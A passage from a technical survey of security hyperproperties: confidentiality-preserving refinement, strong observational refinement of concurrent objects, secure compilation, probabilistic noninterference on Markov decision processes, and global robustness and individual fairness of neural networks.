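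The order also accepts the encryption program that observational determinism (OD) rules out, but it does not let a programmer fix the key at 0, because the published bit would then reduce the secret's shadow to one value. It would still allow a key that is 0 in 99 cases out of 100, because a shadow records only which values are possible. Morgan left probability, loops and concurrency to later work.

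### Kammüller's mechanization in Isabelle

*Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) applies the idea to systems that include people and physical places. The framework, built in the proof assistant Isabelle, describes such a system by its possible states and the steps between them. Kammüller's example is a website that shows aircraft positions. Aircraft fly around certain secretly critical locations, so anyone who sees a plane leave its route can infer that the next location is critical. In the repaired version, the website shows the plane on its official route and stores the true position in a hidden field.

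Every part of the state above the attacker's clearance has a shadow, which initially contains all values of the right type. Kammüller requires that no step of the system shrink a shadow. Unlike Morgan's requirement, this one does not involve comparison with a specification. Kammüller proves on paper that it is equivalent to noninterference. This general result covers parts of the state that have different types, which Isabelle's logic cannot handle in a single theorem, but he does prove noninterference for the aircraft example in Isabelle.

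Suppose a developer adds a public field for each plane's speed, which the system calculates from the true positions. If a plane officially moves one square ahead but really moves diagonally, the website shows a speed of 2 instead of 1, which reveals the detour. The new system is a refinement in the framework's ordinary sense, yet it violates noninterference.

Kammüller's theorem gives conditions that exclude such cases. To prove a refinement, the developer supplies a function that maps each state of the new system to a state of the old one. The refinement preserves secrecy if this function maps the new shadows to the old ones and never maps two new shadows to the same old one. The speed field fails the first condition, because the new shadows shrink and the old ones do not.

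The second condition also excludes some harmless refinements. In Kammüller's example, a developer adds a secret field that marks certain flights as critical, and only those flights avoid critical locations. Nothing leaks, but the old system has no counterpart for the new field. The function has to map it to something another field already maps to, so the theorem does not apply.

### Schedulers and shared objects

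When several threads run at once, a refinement can also give the scheduler new opportunities. The array-based stack in the earlier example let a scheduler learn the secret before deciding which pop took which item. To exclude such implementations, Attiya and Enea define strong observational refinement. It compares two versions of a shared object such as a stack: an implementation O₁ and a specification O₂. O₁ strongly refines O₂ when

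for every program P and every scheduler S₁ for P with O₁, there is a scheduler S₂ for P with O₂ such that P has the same set of traces in both cases.

The traces record only the program's own actions. Each scheduler must fix every step of the object but can leave the program's inputs and coin tosses undetermined, so a single scheduler can still allow many traces.

Ordinary refinement requires only that each trace with O₁ be possible with O₂, and a different scheduler may produce each trace. In the stack example, the secret and the public result are both 0 in one trace and both 1 in another. Each trace is possible with an atomic stack, but no single scheduler for that stack produces exactly these two.

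Strong observational refinement preserves every hyperproperty, including those that are not subset-closed. Attiya and Enea define a program as satisfying a hyperproperty if its trace set under every scheduler belongs to it. Suppose O₁ strongly observationally refines O₂, and a program P satisfies a hyperproperty H with O₂. For any scheduler S₁ of P with O₁, some scheduler S₂ produces the same trace set with O₂. That set is in H, so P satisfies H with O₁ too. The result also covers the probabilities of the program's own coin tosses.

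One can prove strong refinement by finding a forward simulation, a relation between the states of O₁ and O₂. The relation must hold between the initial states. Whenever O₁ takes a step from a related pair of states, O₂ must be able to reach a related state again in zero or more steps, with the same calls and returns. These matching steps cannot depend on what happens later in the run. The array-based stack therefore has no forward simulation to the atomic stack, because the atomic stack would have to fix the order of the pops before the array does.

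Attiya and Enea proved that strong observational refinement and forward simulation are equivalent, but they considered only finite traces. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) found a counterexample with infinite traces. Two threads each add a number to a shared counter. In the specification, an addition takes one step. In the implementation, a thread reads the counter and then tries to store the new value, but the attempt fails if the other thread has read the counter in between. A scheduler can alternate between the threads so that both keep trying forever, whereas with the specification both additions always finish. A forward simulation still exists, because it can match each failed attempt with zero steps of the specification.

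Derrick and colleagues therefore require that whenever the implementation takes a step that the specification does not match, the implementation's state decreases in some order that does not allow endless decrease. They prove that the resulting notion, progressive forward simulation, implies strong observational refinement for infinite traces too, but leave open whether the converse holds.

The stricter relation can be impossible to achieve. When the specification is atomic, this relation coincides with strong linearizability. According to *Impossibility Results for Strong Linearizability* (2025), some common objects have no strongly linearizable implementation from widely available operations such as read, write and swap, even though the same operations are enough for an implementation that is correct by the usual standard.

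In such cases, Attiya and Enea recommend a weaker specification. One of their examples is an operation that reads a whole array while other threads are changing it. The implementation rereads the array until two consecutive readings agree. It strongly refines "take several instantaneous snapshots and return any one of them", but not "take one instantaneous snapshot". The weaker specification makes explicit that a scheduler can influence the result. The array-based stack likewise strongly refines a specification that leaves some items unordered. Since strong refinement preserves noninterference, any program that leaks with this stack also leaks with that specification, where an analyst can find the problem.

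*A Forward Simulation-Based Hierarchy of Linearizable Concurrent Objects* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) uses this approach to construct, for each specification of a common kind, a maximally permissive object that can simulate every implementation that is correct by the usual standard, and no others. By Attiya and Enea's result for finite traces, any hyperproperty that a program satisfies with this object also holds with every correct implementation. Correct implementations differ in how much freedom they give a scheduler. Wang and colleagues checked in Isabelle that the time-stamped queue can simulate the Herlihy–Wing queue, but not vice versa.

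### Compilers

A compiler also replaces one description of a program with a more concrete one, and the compiled program usually runs alongside other people's code. A cryptographic library may provably keep its private key secret in its source language, but if a browser written in C loads the compiled library, an attacker who exploits a memory error in the browser can read the key directly. In *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018) therefore ask which properties a compiled program keeps whatever code it is linked with.

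Let C[P] be a program P linked with an attacker's code C, and let P↓ be the compiled version of P. Let C_S be an attacker in the source language and C_T one in the target language. Abate and colleagues' criteria differ in when one must choose the source attacker that explains an attack on the compiled program.

| What the compiler preserves | Condition |
|---|---|
| All trace properties | For every P, C_T and trace t of C_T[P↓], there is a C_S such that t is also a trace of C_S[P] |
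| All hyperproperties | For every P and C_T, there is a C_S such that C_T[P↓] and C_S[P] have the same traces |
| All relational hyperproperties | For every C_T, there is a C_S such that, for every P, C_T[P↓] and C_S[P] have the same traces |

Relational hyperproperties compare different programs, for instance by requiring that two programs have the same traces. In the first row, each trace may have its own source attacker. In the second, one source attacker must produce all the traces, just as one scheduler S₂ must match S₁. If the traces of C_T[P↓] only had to be a subset of those of C_S[P], the compiler would preserve subset-closed hyperproperties but could violate GNI.

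Preserving trace properties only requires stopping the attacker from interfering with the program's data. To preserve hyperproperties, the compiler and the system around it must also hide the data, and for relational hyperproperties they must hide the code as well.

Earlier researchers mostly aimed for full abstraction, which requires that if no source attacker can tell two programs apart, no target attacker can tell their compiled versions apart. According to *Formalization of security*, Plotkin introduced the notion, and Abadi was among the first to popularize its use for secure compilation. Abate and colleagues show that full abstraction, though hard to achieve, does not guarantee that compilation preserves even safety properties. They call it hopeless when attackers can use side channels such as running time, because it requires hiding every difference between the two programs. Preserving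 noninterference requires only that the compiler protect one program's secrets, and they think this may be possible in specific cases.

Cryptographic programmers write constant-time code, which avoids branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets, so that running time and cache use do not reveal keys. If each trace records the branches and addresses, constant time is a 2-safety hyperproperty, because it requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same record. It is subset-closed, so removing traces cannot violate it, but a compiler also changes the records themselves. For example, a program might select between x and y by computing b·x + (1 − b)·y, where b is a secret bit. An optimizing compiler could replace this with a branch on b, which gives the same result but makes the record depend on the secret. A compiler preserves constant time if the record of each compiled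 run depends only on the record of the source run, because two source runs with equal records then have equal records after compilation.

Recent work has proved the strongest criterion, in the last row of the table, for more realistic languages. Abate and colleagues had proved it only for a simple translation between two small languages. *SecRef* (2025) proves it for verified programs that share changeable memory with unverified code, and *Misquoted No More* (2026) proves it for verified programs that perform input and output. *zkStruDul* (2025) proves a slightly modified version of the criterion for a language in which programmers write cryptographic proofs. The proof in *Misquoted No More* translates each target attacker back into a source attacker, piece by piece. This translation follows the types in the attacker's code, so the theorem covers only well-typed attackers.

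### The price of a stricter order

The main objection to these orders is that they reject many ordinary development steps and require a new proof for each of the others. For example, suppose h is a bit and a program chooses v from {h, 1 − h} in a single step. A programmer might implement this as a choice between the statements "set v to h" and "set v to 1 − h". The possible results are the same, but Morgan's order rejects the change because the attacker can see which statement ran. The extra proofs can take a lot of work. The seL4 team could reuse its earlier refinement proof only because ordinary refinement preserves its security policy. With a stricter order, that proof would not have been enough.

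Proofs of these refinements compose. In Morgan's order, refining one part of a program refines the whole, whatever the other parts do, and a series of refinements is again a refinement. All ordinary refinements that involve only visible variables remain valid, so programmers need new proofs only where hidden variables occur. Attiya and Enea show that several objects together strongly refine their specifications exactly when each does so separately. An object built from simpler ones also keeps its guarantee when those are replaced by strong refinements. One proof about a stack is therefore enough for every program that uses it, and one proof about a compiler is enough for every program it compiles.

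Composition is also why Morgan's order rejects so many refinement steps. If the attacker forgot old values or could not follow the program's control flow, more steps would be acceptable on their own, but programmers could no longer combine them without risking a leak.

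## Probabilistic noninterference and what it does to the paradox

Generalized noninterference (GNI) and Morgan's shadows do not take into account how probable each secret is. Both therefore accept an encryption key that is 0 in 99 cases out of 100, even though an observer who guesses 0 will usually be right. Excluding such a key requires a policy about probabilities. Fixing the probabilities also removes choices that GNI allows, which affects the refinement paradox.

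### Equal probabilities for every secret

James Gray introduced probabilistic noninterference (PNI) in 1991. According to Clarkson and Schneider, researchers had first added probabilities to their models to deal with covert channels and to connect information flow with information theory.

In Clarkson and Schneider's version, a system moves from one state to the next with a fixed probability, which the trace records. Let Pr(s, T, X) be the probability that the system T, started in state s, produces a trace in the set X. Let [t]L be the set of finite traces with the same low events as t. Then

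PNI = { T : T is a probabilistic system, and for all initial states s₁ and s₂ of T with evL(s₁) = evL(s₂), and every finite trace t, Pr(s₁, T, [t]L) = Pr(s₂, T, [t]L) }.

Probabilistic noninterference (PNI) requires that if two initial states look the same to a low observer, each possible observation has the same probability from both. The scheduling assistant has two such states, one for each value of the secret bit h. It satisfies PNI if it tosses a fair coin to choose between slots A and B. It also satisfies PNI with a coin that selects A 99% of the time, provided it uses the same coin for both values of h.

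The encryption program publishes 0 if the message bit m equals the key bit k and 1 otherwise. The key bit must be chosen with a fair coin. With the 99-to-1 key, the program publishes 0 with probability 0.99 when m = 0 and 0.01 when m = 1.

PNI is not hyperliveness. If a system always offers A when h = 0 and always offers B when h = 1, no further runs can make the probabilities equal. Whether PNI is hypersafety depends on the number of states. If the state space is finite, finitely many finite traces can show every transition and its probability, which determine all the probabilities PNI compares. If it is infinite, a finite observation may not settle whether the system violates PNI. Suppose the assistant offers A at once when h = 0, but counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever when h = 1. An auditor who has watched it count to a million cannot rule out that it will offer A next, which would satisfy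 PNI because the formula ignores delays. Gray required a finite state space, so his definition is hypersafety for probabilistic systems. O'Neill and colleagues allowed infinitely many states, and Clarkson and Schneider classify their definition as neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness.

This classification assumes that the auditor can read the probabilities from the traces. An auditor who sees only outcomes has to estimate them from many runs.

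### A leak that GNI misses

Clarkson and Schneider's example of the refinement paradox is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit h. Suppose it picks each option with probability 1/3. When h = 1, two of the options produce the output 1, so the output is 1 with probability 2/3. When h = 0, only one option does, so the probability is 1/3. All four combinations of secret and output are possible, so generalized noninterference (GNI) holds, but probabilistic noninterference (PNI) fails because the probability of each output depends on h.

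The size of the leak can be measured with Shannon's entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If both values of h are equally probable at the start, the observer's uncertainty is 1 bit. After an output of 1, the probability that h = 1 is 2/3, and the remaining uncertainty is

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

An output of 0 leaves the same uncertainty about h, so one run leaks about 0.08 bits. Even this small leak raises the observer's chance of guessing h correctly from 1/2 to 2/3, and repeated runs with the same h would raise it further.

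More generally, if the system copies h to the output with probability q and otherwise outputs the result of a fair coin toss, the output equals h with probability (1 + q)/2.

| Probability q of outputting h itself | Probability that the output equals h | Leak in one run (bits) | GNI | PNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.08 | satisfied | violated |
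| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.71 | satisfied | violated |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | violated | violated |

GNI holds for the first three systems and fails only when one of the four combinations disappears. When q = 0, the system is a fair coin and leaks nothing.

### Why a coin toss cannot be refined

McIver and Morgan use probability to separate the choices a developer may settle from those that must stay random. In their model, a program maps each initial state to a set of probability distributions over final states. Program P refines program Q if, for every initial state, P's set is a subset of Q's.

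The set for a fair coin toss has one member, the distribution that gives 1/2 to each result. Its only non-empty subset is itself, so the toss has no refinement except itself. For example, "set s to 1" does not refine "set s to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each", because it never produces 0, which the original program produces half the time. The set for the open choice "set s to 0 or 1" contains every distribution over 0 and 1, so a developer may refine it to "always 0", "always 1" or a coin with any bias.

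If a specification guarantees that something happens with probability at least p, however its open choices are settled, then every refinement in this sense guarantees it too. A specification that leaves nothing open except the outcomes of random choices has no proper refinement, so refinement can't make its random behaviour reveal secrets. Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf had avoided the paradox in a similar way, since a deterministic process has no proper refinement either. With probabilities, the output can vary as long as its distribution is fixed.

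The earlier argument that each low input must have a unique low output carries over to distributions. For a given low input, let D(s) be the set of distributions over low outputs that a specification allows when the secret is s. Suppose D(s₁) contains a distribution d and D(s₂) contains a different one, d′. A developer can then choose d for s₁ and d′ for s₂, which violates PNI. PNI is therefore guaranteed for every possible set of choices only if every D(s) contains the same single distribution. As before, this assumes that whoever makes the choices can make them depend on the secret.

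For programs without coin tosses, McIver and Morgan's own security criterion still requires a unique low result. It is also stricter than PNI in that it protects the final value of h. It therefore rejects the program "set h to 0". This program erases the old secret, but anyone who knows the program then knows the new value.

### Faithful coins and open choices

The answer depends on the implementation having the probabilities the specification prescribes. Real programs often compute their "random" bits from a starting value, and anyone who can guess that value can predict the bits. A developer might also use ordinary refinement, which ignores probabilities, and treat the coin as a choice the implementation can settle either way. Clarkson and Schneider warn of this for perfect indistinguishability, the requirement that every message lead to the same probability distribution over encrypted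 messages. This requirement is hypersafety for encryption schemes, but it is not subset-closed for trace sets in general, so stepwise refinement does not work for it.

A bigger limitation is that most specifications combine chance with open choices. McIver and Morgan compare two programs, each of which runs after a fair coin has set h:

- Prog0: always set l to 0, or always set l to 1.
- Prog1: always set l to either 0 or 1.

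In Prog0, the developer makes one choice for all runs, so l equals h with probability exactly 1/2. In Prog1, the choice may differ from run to run and depend on h, so the probability that l equals h can be anything from 0, if l is always the opposite of h, to 1, if l is always a copy. The usual models of programs do not distinguish Prog0 from Prog1, so the paradox returns.

Designers would often like to specify something between the two, which is to set l to 0 or 1 in any way that does not depend on h. McIver and Morgan tried adding such a choice to their notation, but ran into the same argument that requires Morgan's attacker to remember overwritten values. If overwriting l erased all trace of its old value, one could insert "set l to h" before the choice and then make the choice by leaving l unchanged, so the supposedly independent choice would leave l equal to h.

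To block the argument, McIver and Morgan keep a separate probability distribution for the hidden variable h, which represents what an observer knows about it. "Set l to h" reveals h and so collapses this distribution, and a later "set l to 0" does not restore it. They considered their model complex and left open whether it could be made practical.

### Refinement with equal probabilities

Heisel, Pfitzmann and Santen, in *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement*, put the condition on probabilities into the definition of refinement. They describe each system together with a window, a channel that shows everything an adversary can observe. The window shows what the adversary is allowed to learn in the specification and what the developer cannot hide in the implementation.

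Heisel and colleagues give the example of a sender who transmits messages to a receiver over an untrusted network. The specification's window shows only the length of each message. The implementation encrypts the messages, and its window shows the encrypted text. The adversary can therefore distinguish more than in the specification, which they consider unavoidable in an implementation. These additional observations matter only if they reveal something about the message beyond its length.

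An implementation preserves confidentiality if it refines the specification's behaviour in the ordinary sense, and if the following holds for any two traces r and s of the specification that look the same through its window. For every possible observation of the implementation,

the probability of that observation when the implementation carries out r = its probability when the implementation carries out s.

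In the example, any two messages of equal length must be equally likely to produce any given encrypted text. If exactly one key turns a given message into a given encrypted text, all keys must be equally probable. A developer who later fixes the key violates the condition, because each message then produces only one encrypted text.

Unlike PNI, this definition permits deliberate disclosure. It requires equal probabilities only where the specification's window shows no difference, so the length of the message may leak. If the designer forgets to include something in that window, the system must hide more than necessary. Heisel and colleagues prove that a series of such refinements is itself such a refinement, but stress that the guarantee covers only perfect implementations.

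The revised definition by Santen, Heisel and Pfitzmann, in *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement is Compositional — Sometimes*, requires the probabilities to agree for every distribution that could resolve the remaining choices. These include choices made by the system's users and those the specification leaves open.

The title refers to what happens when a refined component becomes part of a larger system. Suppose the specification of the communication service has an auxiliary channel on which it always sends the constant 0, and another component displays this 0 in a separate window. The implementation of the service encrypts its messages correctly but sends the key on the auxiliary channel instead of the 0. Taken alone, the implementation preserves confidentiality, because its own window does not show that channel. In the larger system, the adversary sees the encrypted message in one window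 and the key in the other.

Santen and colleagues give a further condition, non-disclosure, under which the refinement also works in the larger system. Roughly, whatever the second window adds to the adversary's observations must be equally probable for any two traces that the specification makes indistinguishable. The key does not meet this condition. Developers therefore have to examine each new context. Morgan's order makes this unnecessary because it also compares the hidden values, so replacing a hidden 0 with a key would already count as a change.

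### Every scheduler or some scheduler

The standard model for systems that mix chance with open choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). In each state, one or more actions are available, and each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The model leaves the choice of action to a scheduler, which assigns to every finite run so far a probability distribution over the available actions. The scheduler's choices can therefore be random and depend on the run's history. Once the scheduler is fixed, every event has a definite probability.

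Let Pr₀(A) and Pr₁(A) be the probabilities that the assistant offers slot A when h = 0 and when h = 1. Both depend on the scheduler. One can require

- that Pr₀(A) = Pr₁(A) for every scheduler, or
- that Pr₀(A) = Pr₁(A) for some scheduler.

Under the first requirement, no way of settling the open choices can leak h through the offer. Removing actions from an MDP can only shrink the set of possible schedulers, so refinement preserves the requirement, as it does a HyperLTL formula with only universal quantifiers. The second requires only that at least one way of settling the choices is secure, so the developer still has to find it and build it into the system.

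A third condition, the probabilistic counterpart of GNI, requires that for every scheduler with one value of h, some scheduler with the other value gives the same probability of A. The table compares the three conditions for different versions of the assistant.

| What the assistant may do | Possible Pr₀(A) | Possible Pr₁(A) | Equal for every scheduler | Equal for some scheduler | Every value can be matched |
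|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer either slot, whatever h is | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Toss a fair coin, whatever h is | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Offer A or toss a coin if h = 0; offer A if h = 1 | 1/2 to 1 | 1 | no | yes | no |
| Toss a coin if h = 0; offer A if h = 1 | 1/2 | 1 | no | no | no |

The paradox appears in the first row, where every probability can be matched, yet the assistant has a refinement that offers A when h = 0 and B when h = 1. Only the assistant in the second row is safe under every scheduler.

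Requiring equality for every scheduler can be too strict, because the scheduler in an MDP has access to the full state, including h, while an operating system's scheduler may not. Excluding schedulers that depend on h requires a model in which schedulers have only partial information about the state.

### What can be checked automatically

HyperPCTL, a logic introduced by Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, can compare probabilities across runs and quantify over schedulers. HyperLTL formulas can always be checked on finite-state systems, but no algorithm can check every HyperPCTL formula on MDPs. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler et al., 2026) reports this result and looks for a part of the logic that is easier to check.

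Comparisons between weighted sums of probabilities, such as the probabilities of reaching a given set of states from two different initial states, can express probabilistic noninterference (PNI) for a program with finitely many secrets and final outputs. This takes one equation for each output and each pair of secrets. Once the scheduler is fixed, each probability can be computed separately. These comparisons do not cover requirements that pairs of runs agree at every step, which need a computationally demanding self-composition.

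To compare the probabilities of reaching two sets T₁ and T₂ from the same initial state, the algorithm works as follows.

1. It extends each state with a record of which of the two sets the run has already visited.
2. It gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to T₁ and −1 for the first visit to T₂. The expected total reward is then the difference between the two probabilities.
3. It computes the smallest and largest expected reward over all schedulers.

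The probabilities agree for every scheduler exactly when both results are 0. They agree for some scheduler exactly when 0 lies between the two results, inclusive, because a scheduler can toss a coin at the start to choose between the two extreme schedulers, and a suitably weighted coin gives any value in between. If the probabilities belong to different initial states, the algorithm treats each state separately and adds the results. This works because a scheduler with memory can behave differently depending on where the run began.

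| Problem on an MDP | Complexity |
|---|---|
| HyperPCTL in general | undecidable |
| One comparison of probabilities of reaching sets of states | at least as hard as any problem in polynomial space; solvable in exponential time |
| The same, with a fixed number of target sets, with targets that a run never leaves, or with a separate scheduler for each probability | polynomial time |
| Equality of two such probabilities for some scheduler without memory or coin tosses | NP-complete |
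| One comparison of probabilities of visiting sets infinitely often | NP-complete |

The exponential time in the second row comes from the record of visited sets, which can take 2ᵐ values for m target sets. In the fourth row, simpler schedulers make the problem harder because a scheduler without memory or coin tosses cannot mix the two extremes, so the search has to find one that gives exactly the required value.

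Gerlach and colleagues tested their new tool on security benchmarks from earlier work on HyperPCTL. It found violations in models with up to 1.4 million states in under ten minutes, and almost all of that time went into building the model. Two existing tools, which search only schedulers without memory or coin tosses, ran out of memory or time on much smaller versions. The comparison covers only the first equation of each benchmark. The new tool also failed on some models, including one with just under a million states.

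### Von Neumann's coin

One of their examples concerns whether a coin must be faithful. John von Neumann found a way to get a fair result from a biased coin by tossing it twice, returning the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starting again. If the coin shows 0 with probability p, the sequences 01 and 10 both have probability p(1 − p), so the result is fair for any p strictly between 0 and 1.

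Gerlach and colleagues let a scheduler choose the bias before each toss, with the probability of tossing a 0 anywhere between 0.59 and 0.61. Using their tool, they find that the two results are no longer equally probable under every scheduler, but that their probabilities always differ by at most 0.1. A worst-case scheduler uses 0.61 for the first toss and 0.59 for the second. The sequence 01 then has probability 0.61 × 0.41 = 0.2501, and 10 has probability 0.39 × 0.59 = 0.2301. Dividing each by their sum, to account for the repetitions, gives a probability of 0.521 that the method returns 0 and 0.479 that it returns 1. The approximation gets worse as the number of bits grows. With a tolerance of 0.1, the property held for 10 bits but not for 100.

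Von Neumann's method can help or harm secrecy, depending on the program. Suppose the scheduler can see the secret. If the scheduling assistant uses the original coin to choose a slot, the probability of A can differ between the two values of h by at most 0.02. With von Neumann's method, it can differ by about 0.04, because the scheduler influences two tosses instead of one. Making the coin fair doesn't help here, because secrecy requires only that the coin have the same bias for both values of h. The encryption program does need a fair key, and von Neumann's method reduces the information that the published bit can leak about the message from about 0.035 bits to about 0.001.

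## Robustness and individual fairness as comparisons between inputs

The scheduling assistant satisfies noninterference when the secret bit does not affect the slot it offers. Similar requirements apply to machine-learning models. A few altered pixels should not change how a model classifies a road sign (robustness), and an applicant's gender should not affect a loan decision (individual fairness). Both requirements compare a model's outputs on two inputs, so they are hyperproperties.

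### Local and global robustness

A classifier is a function f that assigns a label f(x) to every input x. As a system, it is the set of its input-output pairs,

T_f = { (x, f(x)) : x is a possible input }.

Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute f in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights set during training, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use longer traces that also record the values inside the network. The input determines these values, so each input still has exactly one trace.

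Local robustness requires that no input within a distance r of a given sample x₀ change the label. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the version in which the engineer knows the sample's correct label c:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r, f(x) = c.

This is a trace property. The acceptable traces are all pairs (x, y) in which x is further than r from x₀ or y equals c, so an inspector can check each pair alone.

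Other definitions replace c with f(x₀), the label the model gives the sample, whether right or wrong. No trace property is equivalent to this version, for the same reason as with noninterference. Any trace property that accepts both a model that labels everything "cat" and one that labels everything "dog" also accepts a model that labels x₀ "cat" and x₁ "dog", which is not robust if x₁ lies within r of x₀. This version is therefore 2-safety. In practice the difference is small, because one run on x₀ reveals the label, and the rest of the check is the trace property with that label as c. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) call local robustness a safety property in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*.

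A proof of local robustness covers only the surroundings of the chosen sample. Global robustness extends the requirement to every pair of nearby inputs:

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x′).

Global robustness is a 2-safety property because two runs are enough to show a violation, but one never is. Athavale and colleagues cite 2018 work by Seshia and colleagues for this classification. Finkbeiner notes that engineers studied robustness long before the word "hyperproperty" existed, as a guarantee that disturbances will not push a system far from its expected course. For models that output a number, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ instead of equal labels. Its example is a cruise control system, which should not brake or accelerate very differently in two similar situations.

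### Individual fairness and its match with noninterference

Dwork and colleagues introduced individual fairness in 2012 as the requirement that similar people receive similar outcomes. Let M(x) be the probability distribution over outcomes for a person x, let d measure how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and let D measure how different two distributions are. The requirement is

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) for all x and x′.

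This is called a Lipschitz condition, which means that the output may not change faster than the input. If D is the largest difference in the probability of any event, then two applicants who are 0.05 apart may differ by at most five percentage points in their chances of getting the loan. The condition is a form of global robustness with a distance chosen for fairness. The choice of distance is contentious because it determines which applicants count as similar.

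A simpler version requires only that changing a protected attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, change nothing. If s is the protected attribute and n stands for all the other attributes, then

f(s, n) = f(s′, n) for all s, s′ and n.

This is noninterference with different labels on the inputs and outputs:

| Noninterference | Individual fairness |
|---|---|
| High input | Protected attribute |
| Low input | All other attributes |
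| Low output | Decision |
| Low observer | Someone who sees the other attributes and the decision |

With these substitutions, the HyperLTL formula for observational determinism (OD) becomes the fairness condition. An unfair model also leaks information. If a bank's model approves men with a certain income and refuses women with the same income, a clerk who knows the model can infer an applicant's gender from the income and the decision.

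The fairness condition shares a weakness with noninterference, which does not restrict what the low inputs reveal by themselves. If most people in a postcode belong to one ethnic group, a model can refuse everyone who lives there and still satisfy the fairness condition, because changing only the ethnicity in an application would not change the decision.

Researchers often allow the other attributes to differ slightly as well. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) does this, so it can use one formula for both individual fairness and global robustness, which is the case with no protected attributes.

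### Why exact global robustness is impossible

A globally robust classifier on a connected input space gives every input the same label. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, ε is 0.01, and a classifier assigns label A to 0 and label B to 1. In the sequence 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, the label must change between two neighbours. They are only ε apart, so the classifier is not globally robust. The same argument works in any connected input space, because a chain of steps no longer than ε links any two inputs.

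Connectedness is essential here because if the inputs form separate groups more than ε apart, each group can have its own label. Athavale and colleagues explain that earlier fairness verifiers used this fact by dividing the inputs by attributes with discrete values, such as occupation. But those verifiers allowed no change of label within a group, so they could not handle a classifier whose decision depends on a continuous quantity such as income.

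Individual fairness avoids the problem if the other attributes must be exactly equal, because a model can satisfy it by ignoring the protected attribute. The problem remains if incomes may differ by up to ε. A man with income n must then get the same decision as a woman with income n + ε, and she must get the same decision as a man with income n + ε. Two men whose incomes differ by ε therefore get the same decision, and repeating this step shows that people of every income must get the same decision. The numerical version of global robustness avoids this because the output can change by up to δ at each step, and these changes can add up along the chain.

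One repair uses the network's confidence. A classifier usually converts its final values into a probability for each label, chooses the label with the highest probability, and reports that probability as its confidence. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues required equal labels only when the confidence at x exceeds a threshold τ. This condition is asymmetric because it doesn't restrict the confidence at x′. The 2026 paper adds a symmetric version that requires equal labels only when the confidence exceeds τ at both inputs.

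The 2026 paper also illustrates the difference between the asymmetric and symmetric conditions with a small classifier whose input is a single number x. It chooses label 0 with probability eˣ/(eˣ + 1) and label 1 otherwise, so the label changes at x = 0. Its confidence exceeds 75% when x is above ln 3 ≈ 1.10 or below −1.10. With ε = 1.5, the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 violate the asymmetric condition, because the classifier is just over 75% confident of label 0 at 1.1 but chooses label 1 at −0.4. They do not violate the symmetric condition, because the confidence at −0.4 is only 60%. For this classifier and threshold, the asymmetric condition holds for changes up to 1.10 and the symmetric one for changes up to 2.20.

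The symmetric condition suits a system that refuses to decide when its confidence is low, for instance by passing the case to a person. Refusing breaks the chain of steps from label A to label B by putting a zone of refusals between them. This zone has to be wider than ε, so protection against larger changes requires more refusals.

A globally-robust network abstains on an input unless a bound on how fast its outputs can change guarantees that no input within a distance ε has a different label. For example, if the highest score exceeds the next highest by 2, and that gap can shrink by at most 0.5 within ε, the label cannot change and the network does not abstain. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that earlier implementations of this check could certify outputs that were not robust, partly because they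 often estimated the bound with methods that can give too low a value. They wrote a new certifier and proved it correct in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification.

A model whose confidence never reaches the threshold satisfies both conditions even if it is not robust. Athavale and colleagues reply that an accurate model with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and they leave the problem to research on calibration, which means making a model's confidence match how often it is right.

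### Verifying a network against its copy

A tool can verify global robustness or fairness by self-composition, which joins two copies of the network into a product network. The tool then searches for a pair of inputs x and x′ that are close enough, or that differ in the protected attribute, but receive different labels. If it proves that no such pair exists, the property holds.

The tools described here mainly handle networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0. For any fixed choice of which sums are positive, the whole network is linear, and standard methods solve the remaining problem quickly. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns of positive and negative sums, and the product network has up to 2²ⁿ. For seven neurons, these limits are 128 and 16,384.

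Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that noninterference and a fairness condition that compares a person with a counterfactual one are both co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known algorithm can efficiently prove, for every network, that none exists. Checking that outputs stay within given limits, which involves only one run at a time, is also co-NP-complete, so comparing two runs is no harder in this worst-case sense. In practice, though, tools that compare two runs have been limited to much smaller networks.

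Speed depends on how well a tool estimates the difference between the two copies. A small network in the 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues illustrates this. It has inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), output = a + b.

Suppose each input differs by at most 0.1 between the copies. A tool that examines each copy separately finds that a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. The output lies between 0 and 3, so the tool can only show that the two outputs differ by at most 3. A tool that tracks the differences finds that x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each change by at most 0.2. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4.

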